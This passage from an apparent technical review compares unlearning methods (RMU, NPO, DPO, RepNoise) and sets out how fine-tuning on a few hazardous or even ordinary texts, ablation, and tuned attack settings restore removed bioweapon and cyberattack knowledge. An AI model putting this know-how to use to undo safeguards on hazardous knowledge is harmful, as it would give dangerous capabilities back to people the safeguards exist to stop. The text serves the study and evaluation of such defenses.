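Someone who wants to remove RMU's added vector while a model runs has to know that it is there and estimate its direction. Fine-tuning requires neither, so anyone who can train the model can try it, including customers of companies that offer fine-tuning as a service. If ordinary training disables the block, these customers may restore the hazardous answers without meaning to.

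Fine-tuning is also harder to interpret than ablation, because it can put new facts into the weights. Relearning is the return of unlearned knowledge through further training. That training may disable whatever blocks facts the weights still hold, or it may teach the model those facts again, and both raise the WMDP score.

### Uncovering and teaching again

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish recovering knowledge left in the weights from teaching it again. They train an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that don't follow from them.

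Suppose a model has unlearned 1,000 independent facts and a researcher trains it on 800 of them. If unlearning erased the facts, the model learns the 800 but still has to guess at the other 200. If unlearning only blocked them, training on the 800 tends to disable the block, which brings back the other 200 too. Accuracy on the 800 doesn't distinguish these cases, because the model can learn those facts from the training either way. The share of the 200 that the model recovers is a lower limit on how much knowledge survived, because training may disable the block only partly.

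Two things could inflate that share. The facts may not be fully independent, as when two questions concern the same virus. Training can also improve a model's test-taking, since a model that learns to avoid implausible options will score above 25% without knowing the answers. Giving the same training to a model that never knew the facts would show the size of this second effect.

According to Łucki and colleagues' summary of the work, RMU and two other methods failed the test because training on part of the unlearned knowledge brought back other parts that weren't directly related to it.

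Most other experiments don't split the facts this way, but their training texts differ in how much they reveal about the answers. The less a text reveals, the better the evidence that a recovery uncovered something. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, used the least revealing text of all, a collection of ordinary web pages called OpenWebText. These are the results for plain RMU, with each recovered share calculated from the study's own scores:

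| Training text | Study | Model | Amount | Weights trained | Subject tested | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology abstracts | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 5 samples | LoRA adapter | Biology | 94% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity text | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 5 samples | LoRA adapter | Cybersecurity | 94% |
| Hazardous documents | Ataee and Triantafillou | Zephyr-7B | 50 documents | LoRA adapter | Average of both | 99% |
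| Hazardous documents | Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 documents | LoRA adapter | Average of both | 99% |
| Hazardous documents | Ataee and Triantafillou | Llama-3.2-3B | 50 documents | LoRA adapter | Average of both | 99% |
| General biology papers | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 10 samples | LoRA adapter | Biology | 92% |
| General biology papers | Łucki and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 1,000 samples | LoRA adapter | Biology | Full |
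| Web pages | Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B | 1,000 steps | Not stated | Biology | 99% |
| Web pages | Doshi and Stickland | Zephyr-7B | 1,000 steps | Not stated | Cybersecurity | 97% |
| Web pages | Doshi and Stickland | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | Not stated | Biology | 102% |
| Web pages | Doshi and Stickland | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 steps | Not stated | Cybersecurity | 100% |

### Training on hazardous text

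Li and colleagues' own test is the least informative. They trained the unlearned model on the whole cybersecurity forget set, which restored its score, but that much text could have taught the model the answers again. They may also have used CUT rather than RMU.

Łucki and colleagues used far less text, training an adapter on five abstracts from the biology forget set for three passes, or 15 updates. The released RMU model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, two points below the original Zephyr's. Its MMLU score rose from 57.1% to 58.0%, so the training also repaired most of the small loss in general ability.

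A rise of 32.5 points is about 414 questions, so to explain the recovery, each of the five abstracts would have had to supply the answers to about 83. Hardly any of the recovery can have come from the text. The figure is the best result with five samples, so it slightly overstates the recovery, but by far too little to change this conclusion.

Ataee and Triantafillou trained on 50 documents, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 32.9% to 69.4%, compared with 69.8% before unlearning. The gain is about 465 questions, or nine per document. That is still a lot for one document to teach, but the question writers drew on the same papers that make up the forget set, so it is more plausible here than with five abstracts that the model learned the answers from the training text.

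Their results include a useful control. Three of their twelve unlearning methods barely changed this Llama model, and they gave these intact models the same 50 documents. One of them, unlearned with a method called ATU, went from 69.8% to 70.5% in biology. It had been getting 30.2% of the questions wrong, and the training fixed about 2% of those errors. The RMU model had been getting 67.1% wrong, and the same training fixed 54% of its errors. If the documents contained many of the answers, the intact model should have gained more from them. (The questions an intact model misses are probably harder than average, so the comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat.)

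The training also undid the damage to neighboring subjects. On the MMLU questions closest to the hazardous topics, RMU had lowered the model's scores from 77.5% to 60.0% in biology and from 75.0% to 50.0% in computer security. Both scores returned exactly to their original values, though the question sets are small. The same change seems to restore both the hazardous answers and ordinary biology, as we would expect if one detector was interfering with both.

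### Why a few samples restore a whole subject

The simplest version of RMU's change, in which a layer adds (d·m)·c·u to the residual stream, shows how so little text can have such a wide effect. Here m is the MLP's internal vector for a piece of text, and d is the detector. Let g be the rate at which the model's prediction error grows as the activation moves along u. The gradient of the error with respect to d is then c·g·m, and one update with step size λ changes the detector to

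d − λ·c·g·m

Now take a different text, with internal vector m′. The detector's response to it changes from d·m′ to

d·m′ − λ·c·g·(m·m′)

The update weakens the response to the second text in proportion to m·m′, which is large when the two texts activate the same neurons, even if they share no facts. Fine-tuning on an abstract about one virus therefore weakens the detector for questions about all other viruses.

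The other factor, g, is large when the added vector ruins the model's predictions on the training text. On hazardous abstracts, g and m·m′ are both large. On general biology they are probably somewhat smaller. On Wikipedia text the detector doesn't activate, so training has no damage to repair. The original training also already adjusted the model to predict such text well, so moving slightly along u should make little difference on average. Most optimizers rescale the gradient, so the share of it that points at the detector is what matters in practice.

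An adapter could also learn to cancel what the detector adds, without changing the detector itself. Ablation along u subtracts u(uᵀW) from the output weights W. That matrix is the product of one column and one row, so every adapter in the table can represent it exactly, as could one of rank 1. Removing directions at the three layers RMU had changed was enough for full recovery in Zephyr, and an adapter that learned the same correction would get the same result. Nobody has shown that trained adapters do this.

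### Cybersecurity text that restores biology

Dang and colleagues, who added random noise during unlearning, ran an experiment similar to Deeb and Roger's. They trained models that had unlearned both biology and cybersecurity on 5 to 1,000 samples from only one of the two forget sets. Training on text from either subject restored that subject's score and also led to a recovery in the other.

This text is hazardous, but hardly any of it concerns biology, the subject in which the knowledge returned. Exploit code from GitHub, for example, has almost nothing to do with virology. This makes the text a better test for the biology questions than general biology papers.

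It also suggests that the blocks on the two subjects aren't independent. RMU trains the same three layers for both, and its two target vectors have a cosine of about 0.75, so canceling one removes about a third of the other's length. An adapter that learned to cancel the direction they share would remove more than that. The detector might also be partly shared, since RMU trains it to separate both forget sets from the same Wikipedia text.

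When a developer uses RMU to block several subjects at once, the blocks share a weakness. Someone trying only to teach the model more about network security could accidentally restore its blocked biology knowledge.

### General biology papers

In their other main test, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on general biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected as a retain set. Training on ten papers raised the model's score to 61.6%, and training on 1,000 restored it fully. In the ten-paper runs, MMLU fell by less than two points.

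After fine-tuning on ten harmless papers, the model scores within a point of its score after fine-tuning on five hazardous abstracts. The comparison isn't exact because the sample counts differ, but if fine-tuning were teaching the model the answers, we would expect a much lower score after the harmless papers. Instead, the model regained about 400 correct answers on topics those papers don't cover.

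The examples that Łucki and colleagues call "unrelated" are biology papers that share much of the hazardous papers' vocabulary, so the label is a little loose. The shared vocabulary probably explains why the examples work so well. RMU scrambles some of their text, and training on that text weakens the detector, as the gradient formula predicts. The overlap doesn't weaken the evidence that the knowledge survived, since knowing words like "virus" and "host" isn't enough to answer the questions. It matters more for predicting who might undo the unlearning by accident. A likely example is a university department that fine-tunes a hosted RMU model on its own immunology papers.

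In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) call the general phenomenon "benign relearning". Ataee and Triantafillou cite the paper as evidence that benign data can bring back forgotten knowledge.

### Web pages and Wikipedia

Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the released RMU version of Zephyr and a Llama-3-8B-Instruct that they had unlearned themselves. They trained on OpenWebText for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. Biology accuracy returned to 65.7% in Zephyr, compared with 66.3% before unlearning, and to 72.0% in Llama, compared with 71.0% before unlearning. They write that 100 steps were usually enough for full recovery.

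They also tried to make the models forget biology as a whole, using Wikipedia articles on biology as the forget set, and tested them on the biology-related subjects in MMLU. The same fine-tuning recovered essentially all the lost accuracy in Llama and 91% of it in Zephyr. This is weaker evidence that fine-tuning uncovers hidden knowledge, because a large sample of the web contains plenty of general biology that the models could have relearned.

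Łucki and colleagues also fine-tuned on WikiText, the text in their experiments least related to hazardous knowledge, but they plot those results without giving exact scores.

Fine-tuning on WikiText should be less effective at undoing RMU than fine-tuning on other general text, because WikiText is also RMU's retain set. The unlearned model predicts Wikipedia text about as well as the original does, so further training on it has little to correct and probably doesn't change the detector much.

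OpenWebText is different, and Doshi and Stickland measured the difference. RMU raised perplexity on it from 7.90 to 8.49 in Zephyr and from 13.6 to 16.5 in Llama. So something was already going wrong on ordinary web pages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error per token, so the rise in Llama corresponds to an extra error of

ln(16.5 ÷ 13.6) ≈ 0.19

per token. On hazardous text, Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU multiplied a closely related Llama model's perplexity by about 10,000, an extra error of about 9.2 per token. If scrambling is equally costly wherever it occurs, the model would need to be scrambling only about 2% of the tokens in web pages to produce the rise. For Zephyr the same calculation gives just under 1%. These are rough figures from different models, and general drift could account for some of the rise. But news stories about outbreaks and data breaches could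 easily supply that many tokens, and training on them would push directly against the detector.

Web pages may work so well for reasons besides scrambled tokens. The learning rate could matter, since large enough updates might break a delicate detector regardless of the text, and the number of steps may matter too. Doshi and Stickland don't state their learning rate, or whether they trained an adapter or all the weights. They also note that performance varies a lot between checkpoints from the same RMU training run, so two RMU models may differ in how easily they recover.

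A direct test would be to fine-tune an unlearned model after removing every web page that it predicts worse than the original model does. If this recovered much less knowledge than fine-tuning on all the pages, the text that sets off the detector would be the cause. If it recovered just as much, the learning rate or the number of steps would be a better explanation.

Whatever the cause, the recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, because web pages contain few answers to specialist questions about pathogens. It also means a company can't rely on screening customers' training data for hazardous material to decide when to repeat the unlearning.

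### How RMU compares with NPO and DPO

Łucki and colleagues gave the same adapter training to their NPO model, which they had trained to make correct answers less likely, and to their DPO model, which they had trained to refuse. These are the scores afterward, with recovered shares in brackets:

| Training text and test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hazardous samples, biology | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
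| The same, with questions in chat format | 60.3% (90%) | 47.6% (49%) | 60.7% (92%) |
| 10 general biology samples, biology | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |
| 5 hazardous samples, cybersecurity | 41.7% (94%) | 40.0% (74%) | 40.0% (71%) |
| The same, with questions in chat format | 40.4% (89%) | 40.5% (88%) | 39.4% (67%) |

In biology, NPO clearly resists recovery better than RMU. The other rankings are less stable. DPO recovers less than RMU in plain format but about the same in chat format, and NPO's advantage in cybersecurity disappears in chat format. The recovered shares in cybersecurity are also imprecise. NPO had removed only about ten points there, so the choice of questions alone gives its share a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

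Łucki and colleagues also used different training data, with plain text for RMU and multiple-choice questions made from the text for NPO and DPO. The questions should have helped the NPO and DPO models recover the knowledge, because they resemble the test. But a question is usually shorter than an abstract, so each sample gave these models less text to train on. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

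Like NPO, the DPO model recovered more slowly than RMU in plain format, even though it had learned only to refuse. So, as with ablation, NPO's resistance doesn't show that it erased more knowledge. The changes NPO and DPO make are more diffuse and probably just take more updates to undo. With 1,000 general biology samples, all three models recovered fully.

Fine-tuning on ten harmless papers also restored more knowledge in the NPO model than fine-tuning on five hazardous samples did. If NPO had erased the facts and training had to teach them again, the hazardous samples should have restored more. The number of samples seems to have mattered more than their content.

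Ataee and Triantafillou's larger dose of training narrows the gap further. These are the recovered shares, averaged over biology and cybersecurity:

| Model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 99% | 72% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 95% | 111% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 91% | 89% |

NPO still prevents some of the recovery in Zephyr, but the two Llama models recover almost everything. DPO had lowered the Llama-3.1-8B score by only 5.3 points, so its 111% recovery has a standard error of roughly 16 percentage points and is consistent with full recovery.

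The original results look quite different because they are in points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B regained 27.4 points after RMU, 15.9 after NPO and 5.9 after DPO. DPO's figure is small because DPO had removed very little, so it doesn't show that DPO is the most durable.

The same problem affects a correlation that Ataee and Triantafillou report. Unlearning methods that caused a larger shift in the model's sensitivity to hazardous text also regained more accuracy afterward, with a rank correlation of 0.65 over 11 methods. They suggest that the shift helps predict how a model will respond to later training. But on this Llama model, every method that lowered the hazardous scores without wrecking the model regained at least 95% of the points lost. The points regained therefore nearly equaled the points lost, and the correlation may only mean that methods that change the model more also lower its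 scores more.

### Models that resist because they are broken

Some unlearned models barely recover. Gradient ascent trains a model to predict the forget set badly, and Ataee and Triantafillou's version left Llama-3.1-8B at 24.7% in biology, where it remained after training on the 50 documents. Its forgetting would count as fully durable if recovery were the only measure.

But the model had also lost nearly all its other knowledge, so the low recovery is not good evidence that the unlearning lasts. Its accuracy on general MMLU questions was 26.8%, barely above guessing, and the training raised it only to 28.7%.

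Training can partly restore the knowledge even when unlearning has also damaged the model's general ability. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr to chance accuracy on both hazardous subjects and nearly to chance on MMLU, but training on the same 50 documents recovered 16.5 points on WMDP, or 55% of what it had lost. Fifty documents are far too few to teach a model two technical subjects, so much of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

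Fine-tuning a model to recover the knowledge can also lower its general performance. When Łucki and colleagues trained their DPO cybersecurity model on five hazardous samples, its MMLU score in chat format fell from 51.8% to 37.2%, while the comparable loss for RMU was about three points.

### Scores from different studies

The same released RMU model starts at 29.9% accuracy in biology in Łucki and colleagues' experiments and at 14.6% in Doshi and Stickland's. Łucki and colleagues always count the highest-scoring of the four letters as the model's answer, so even a scrambled model gets about a quarter right by luck. Doshi and Stickland apparently count unanswered questions as wrong. Their figures imply that the model answered only about 37% of the questions and got 39% of those right.

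Mixing the two baselines can change a recovered share a lot. If an attack raised the model's score to 40%, the recovered share would be 49% using Doshi and Stickland's original and unlearned scores, but 29% using Łucki and colleagues' scores. The shares close to 100% are more reliable, because a model that is back at its original score has recovered fully, whatever its score after unlearning.

The lower baseline also makes weak attacks look strong. Doshi and Stickland found that translating the questions into Hindi doubled this model's biology accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%, which is no better than it does in English under Łucki and colleagues' scoring. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 32%, so the translation mostly got the model to answer more often. Fine-tuning on web pages raised overall accuracy to 65.7%, which is too high to be explained by the model answering more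 often.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with three to eight billion parameters. Ataee and Triantafillou also ran RMU on Qwen3-32B, but it never lowered the model's scores on hazardous knowledge, so there was no lost knowledge to restore. A larger model might store the same facts more redundantly, which would make them harder to erase, but these experiments aren't enough to show whether that is true. The studies also mostly report one run per setting.

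A multiple-choice score doesn't show that a model can use what it knows. Łucki and colleagues attacked the RMU model with adversarial prefixes instead of training it. Some prefixes restored most of its correct multiple-choice answers, but the model still couldn't hold a conversation. Others restored fluent conversation, but with confident, often wrong answers. Fine-tuning may restore both abilities together, since training on ordinary text rewards fluent predictions, but testing this would require the model to write out its answers.

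## How a fixed vector compares with noising toward a distribution

Li and colleagues never claimed that RMU would survive fine-tuning. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) designed the defense in *Representation Noising* to survive it. The defense is meant to stop someone who downloads a chat model that refuses harmful requests, then trains it on harmful questions with compliant answers. The developer can't intervene after releasing the weights, so the protection has to be in them already. The defense succeeds if the attacker needs more training than they can carry out.

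RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise instead of toward one vector. This is an obvious thing to try after RMU, because RMU's block is easy to remove largely because it adds nearly the same vector everywhere, and noise centered on zero has no such vector to remove.

### RepNoise's three losses

RepNoise trains a model to minimize

total loss = harmless loss + w₁ · noise loss − w₂ · log(harmful loss)

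where w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. (Rosati and colleagues call them α and β, but the two letters trade places between their formula and their algorithm.)

The harmless loss is the ordinary next-token prediction error on harmless answers. It allows activations to change as long as the predictions stay good, whereas RMU's retain loss keeps activations near their original values.

The harmful loss is the same kind of error, measured on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training increase it. RepNoise computes this loss at every layer, using the logit lens, and averages the results. The loss can grow without limit and overwhelm the other two terms. Taking its logarithm prevents that, since the push to increase the loss then weakens as the loss grows.

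The noise loss compares activations on harmful answers with draws from N(0, I), the Gaussian distribution whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If it used squared distance, as RMU does, the fresh draws would cancel out on average, as they did when Dang and colleagues redrew the random vector at every update. Training would then shrink the activations to zero instead of making them look random.

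RepNoise therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of vectors. It needs a measure of similarity between two vectors, here

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² ÷ 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls, and RepNoise combines several widths. For activations a and a′ and noise draws n and n′,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(n, n′) − 2 · average k(a, n)

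If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The noise loss heavily penalizes the outcome that RMU's forget loss rewards most, which is every activation sitting at one fixed point. A draw from N(0, I) with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, and two draws are about 90 apart. With a single kernel width of 64, used here for simplicity, MMD² would be about 0.15 if every activation were zero and about 0.63 if every activation sat at one fixed point of length 64.

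RepNoise applies the noise loss to what each MLP adds to the residual stream, W·m(ℓ), rather than to the stream itself, because the stream changes little from one layer to the next. It also needs paired data, with a harmful answer and a safe answer to each harmful question. A mask leaves out the tokens that the pair shares, so the noise loss applies to the harmful answer but not to the question, which the model must still be able to process in order to refuse it.

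### The two methods side by side

| | RMU | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Target on harmful text | One fixed vector, c·u | The distribution N(0, I) |
| Where it applies | The residual stream after one layer | Each MLP's contribution, at every layer |
| Which tokens | All tokens in a passage | Tokens of the harmful answer only |
| Raises prediction error directly | No | Yes, at every layer |
| Weights changed | Output weights of three MLPs | All weights |
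| Data needed | Hazardous documents and unrelated text | Harmful questions, each with a harmful and a safe answer |
| Intended adversary | Someone who can only send prompts | Someone who can fine-tune the weights |

Despite these differences, either target, if reached exactly, would remove all information about a harmful text from the activation. Let X be the text and Z an activation the model computes for it. At the exact minimum of RMU's forget loss, Z is the same vector for every token of every harmful text. With noising, Z would be a fresh random draw made independently of the text. In both cases the mutual information I(X; Z) is zero, so later layers could not recover anything about X from Z.

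The methods differ in how close training gets to these ideals, at how many layers, and how easily someone can undo what training does instead. RMU's training mostly adds a constant vector to the activations, which ablation can undo. RepNoise penalizes this particular shortcut, since adding a constant to every activation moves their average away from zero and worsens the match with N(0, I).

There is at least one other shortcut, though. Suppose that an MLP's contributions y on harmful text have average μ and covariance matrix Σ. Then

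y′ = Σ^(−1/2) · (y − μ)

has an average of zero and a variance of one in every direction. It matches the noise in both respects, yet anyone who knew μ and Σ could recover y exactly. Undoing this would take a matrix of nearly 17 million numbers per layer, compared with 4,096 for RMU's direction, so RepNoise should be much harder to reverse by hand. Whether its training does anything of this kind is an open question. And since RepNoise noises only what the MLPs add, the contributions of attention also remain in the stream, even if the noise drowns them out.

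### Activations that only look random

Rosati and colleagues justify the noise loss with information theory. They start from an existing model of how likely training is to move a network from one set of weights to another, which depends on how far the loss must fall and on the gradients along the way. They argue that the starting weights least likely to lead to a harmful model are those that minimize I(X; Z) on harmful text. A network's output Y can't contain more information about its input X than the activations Z it is computed from, so I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z), and reducing I(X; Z) limits I(X; Y). They drop the random terms from the original model and set another term to zero, though they acknowledge that the term they set to zero might matter a great deal. Their argument is also about activations, while fine-tuning changes weights, and RMU shows that a small change in weights can greatly change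 activations.

RepNoise uses Gaussian noise only during training. A finished RepNoise model adds no noise when it runs, so the same text always produces the same activations. This point is not in the RepNoise paper, but it follows from how the method works.

Second, MMD tests whether the activations, taken together, look like a Gaussian sample, not whether each one is independent of its text. Activations can pass this test and still identify their texts, just as a library could give every book a random shelf number and a reader with the catalog could still find each one.

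In a network without randomness, I(X; Z) equals the entropy of Z, which measures how much Z varies. At RMU's minimum, Z doesn't vary, so the information is zero. RepNoise's noise loss instead trains Z to look like a Gaussian sample, which requires Z to vary a lot, and only the text can make it vary. The exact minimum of that loss would therefore preserve a lot of information about the text, possibly all of it.

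The theory behind RepNoise avoids this problem because it compares the distribution of Z for each text with N(0, I). But without randomness, that distribution is a single point, and the KL divergence the theory uses to measure the difference would be infinite. Switching to MMD gave Rosati and colleagues a loss they could compute, but it also changed which representations minimize it.

Gaussian-looking activations are therefore poor evidence that the model has lost any information. RepNoise could still work, because information can survive in a form that later layers can't use, and fine-tuning might take a long time to make it usable again.

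The probe results fit the same pattern, since the version of RepNoise that defended better had removed less information from the activations. Rosati and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from a model's activations whether an answer was harmful. For the version behind their main results, average probe accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than for the original model, which could be chance. An earlier version, with β set to 4, lowered probe accuracy more clearly. But in their tuning experiments, fine-tuning overcame the defense at that value of β, producing a harmfulness score of 0.65, compared with 0.12 for the main version.

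These probes are a limited test because they check whether a model distinguishes harmful from harmless content, which it needs to do to refuse, and not whether it retains any particular dangerous fact. Still, they give little reason to think that RepNoise's resistance comes from removing information.

### Harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B-chat

In the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-chat with 10,000 pairs based on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions in 14 categories. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored its replies to new questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before the attack, the original model and the RepNoise version both scored 0.05.

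| Defense | 1,000 samples, lowest rate | 10,000 samples, lowest rate | 10,000 samples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| More refusal training | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Raising the harmful loss only | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Harmless and harmful losses, no noise | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

After 10,000 samples at the lowest learning rate, the RepNoise model scored 0.12 and the undefended model scored 0.74. The other defenses in the table had failed by then. These scores, like Zou and colleagues' compliance rates, can't be compared with WMDP accuracy.

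The attack used the same samples as the defense, which is the easiest case for a defender. But the result held when Rosati and colleagues trained the defense on half the data and attacked with the other half, and when they left whole categories, such as crime or violence, out of the defense and attacked with those. No score in these tests exceeded 0.14.

The defended model also stayed useful. Its MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. But it became more cautious. The share of safe but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions it answered fully fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it partially refused more of them. RMU has a similar but more severe side effect, in which the model produces gibberish in response to the word "pathogens".

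To test what the noise contributes, Rosati and colleagues removed one term of RepNoise at a time. The row labels in their table are ambiguous, but they write that the noise term without the harmful loss left the model worse off than no defense. That fits the row that scored 0.77 after the weakest attack, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model. The other row must then be RepNoise without noise, which scored 0.08 after the weakest attack and 0.71 after 10,000 samples at the highest rate. With both terms, RepNoise scored 0.08 and 0.12 on the same two attacks.

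The noise made a large difference against the strongest attack, but only when combined with a loss that RMU doesn't have. RepNoise with the noise term alone, the version closest to RMU, didn't protect the model at all.

### The layer-freezing test

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's resistance to its depth, meaning that it changes activations throughout the model. To test this, they froze some layers while applying RepNoise and then ran three of the attacks.

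| Layers frozen during the defense | 1,000 samples, lowest rate | 10,000 samples, lowest rate | 1,000 samples, middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense at all | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

Freezing layers 0–10 removed the defense entirely. Against the weakest attack, the resulting model did worse than one with no defense.

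Freezing the top 12 layers made almost no difference, so RepNoise evidently doesn't need to change every layer. It needs to change the early layers and, to some extent, the middle ones. RMU already changes early layers (5 to 7 in Zephyr), so changing early layers can't be enough to make a block last. RMU might be missing changes to the middle layers, or it might be missing the harmful loss.

Freezing only the last layer raised the score after 10,000 samples to 0.67, but freezing layers 20–31, which include the last layer, raised it only to 0.13. This inconsistency may be due to chance, because the outcome also depends heavily on the random seed.

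### Where RepNoise breaks

With three different seeds, RepNoise models scored 0.11, 0.75 and 0.77 after the attack with 10,000 samples at the highest rate. The main results use the first seed. Rosati and colleagues say they didn't pick it for its results, but they apparently tuned the other settings with it, which would favor it. They also describe the third seed as especially durable in their text, which contradicts their table. Doubling the learning rate of the defense training raised the score after the same attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and a second pass over the defense data raised it to 0.78. A developer who uses RepNoise would have to attack each finished model to find out whether the defense worked.

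A determined attacker can also get past a RepNoise model that passes these tests. Rosati and colleagues report that training on 10,000 samples, at a learning rate higher than the three used in the main experiment, brought the score to 0.74, the same as for an undefended model. Training for longer also worked. They write that RepNoise should not yet count as a comprehensive defense.

Changing the attack data can also defeat RepNoise. An attack with 100 questions from HEX-PHI, another set of harmful questions, raised the score to 0.74, while the same attack with BeaverTails questions reached only 0.06. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the defense's training data brought the HEX-PHI score down to 0.01. RepNoise therefore seems to cover little beyond the kind of text it was trained on. This is a serious weakness for a released model, because the developer has to guess in advance what data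 an attacker will use.

Fine-tuning on harmless data made both models slightly more harmful. After training on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, the original model's harmfulness score rose from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale judged by GPT-4. The score of a model defended with a version of RepNoise rose more, from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues still count this as a successful defense because 2.13 is low.

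Low scores can also be misleading, because the classifier rates gibberish as harmless. At some learning rates, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 after the attack because it had stopped writing fluently. The same thing often happened when RepNoise was tested on smaller Qwen models. A developer may be content with this result, but, as with gradient ascent, it isn't evidence that the harmful knowledge is gone.

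*TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for models under fine-tuning and other tampering, addresses both problems. For each model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. RepNoise's score of 0.12 comes from a few fixed settings, and a search like this would probably have found the settings that reach 0.74.

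*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) also warns against relying too heavily on defenses of this type in their current state. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, lists building defenses that hold across different configurations as an unsolved problem.

### RMU and RepNoise under the same attacks

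The results so far come from different models, harmful material and measures. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared RMU and RepNoise under the same conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to unlearn hazardous biology with these and six other methods, and saved eight versions of the model per method. For each method, they chose the version that best balanced forgetting and general ability, and attacked it in 11 ways.

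Five of the attacks change only the prompt. The other six tamper with the model, by disturbing its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it. The fine-tuning data came from hazardous biology papers, general biology papers or Wikipedia. These are the biology scores on WMDP, with the recovered shares calculated from them:

| Method | Before attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Recovered share after tampering | MMLU before attack (%) |
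|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70% | 59 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88% | 59 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91% | 61 |

RMU held up better against tampering than RepNoise did, even though RepNoise was built to resist tampering. The eight-point gap is about four standard errors, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. RepNoise did better against prompts, which RMU was built to resist. The best prompt raised RMU's score by eight points and RepNoise's by one, but the difference between their final scores is only about two standard errors.

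This result is surprising, but it may not settle how well RepNoise works. Che and colleagues trained every method on 1,600 passages from hazardous biology papers, with Wikipedia as the harmless text. These passages are unpaired, so there is no shared question to mask and no safe answer to contrast with the harmful one. Rosati and colleagues had found RepNoise much more fragile without paired data. RepNoise also needs a lot of data. In their tests, 10,000 attack samples at the lowest rate raised the score to 0.68 when the defense had used 1,000 pairs, but only to 0.10 when it had used 2,500. On the other hand, Rosati co-wrote the comparison, so a careless implementation of his method seems unlikely.

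Che and colleagues chose versions by their performance before any attack, which may also have affected the comparison. A version with more RepNoise training might have resisted longer but lost some general ability. Their table also gives only the most successful tampering attack on each method, which may not be the same attack for both.

The training in these attacks was brief. Che and colleagues report at most 16 updates on no more than 128 examples, although their appendix lists some runs with 50 updates on 400 examples. Doshi and Stickland completely restored an RMU version of the same Llama model with 1,000 steps on web pages. RMU's 70% is therefore better read as slightly slower recovery than RepNoise's, not as a loss of 30% of the knowledge.

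A single update on 64 general biology passages restored much of the knowledge in models trained with six of the eight methods, raising their scores by more than 25 points. As with Łucki and colleagues' five abstracts, this is too little training to have taught the models the answers, so it must mostly have disabled a block on knowledge they still had. The eight methods include some that train outputs and some that train activations, so this fragility isn't specific to RMU's fixed vector. The only method to resist nearly all the fine-tuning was TAR, which trains against simulated attackers, but its model could barely write fluently.

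Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested both methods on much simpler knowledge. They trained small models of 100 million parameters on English and Korean and had them unlearn Korean. They trained others on arithmetic and had them unlearn multiplication and division. When fine-tuned on the unlearned material, the RMU models relearned it quickly. RepNoise was one of the methods designed to resist relearning, but its resistance also weakened markedly as fine-tuning increased from 40 steps to 500.

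Neither comparison isolates the effect of using a distribution instead of a fixed vector. RepNoise also raises the loss on harmful data, works at every layer and changes every weight, and any of these could explain a difference from RMU. A direct test would keep RMU's layers, weights and data, replace only its squared distance to c·u with MMD to a Gaussian, and fine-tune both models the same way. Rosati and colleagues' test of the noise term alone comes closest, and it suggests that changing the target wouldn't be enough.

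## Changes meant to make the forgetting last

Changing what RMU pushes activations toward doesn't seem to be enough to make the forgetting last. Other methods change more of the training. Some unlearn the text in stages, some simulate fine-tuning attacks before release, and some move the model's useful abilities into new weights.

### Unlearning in stages

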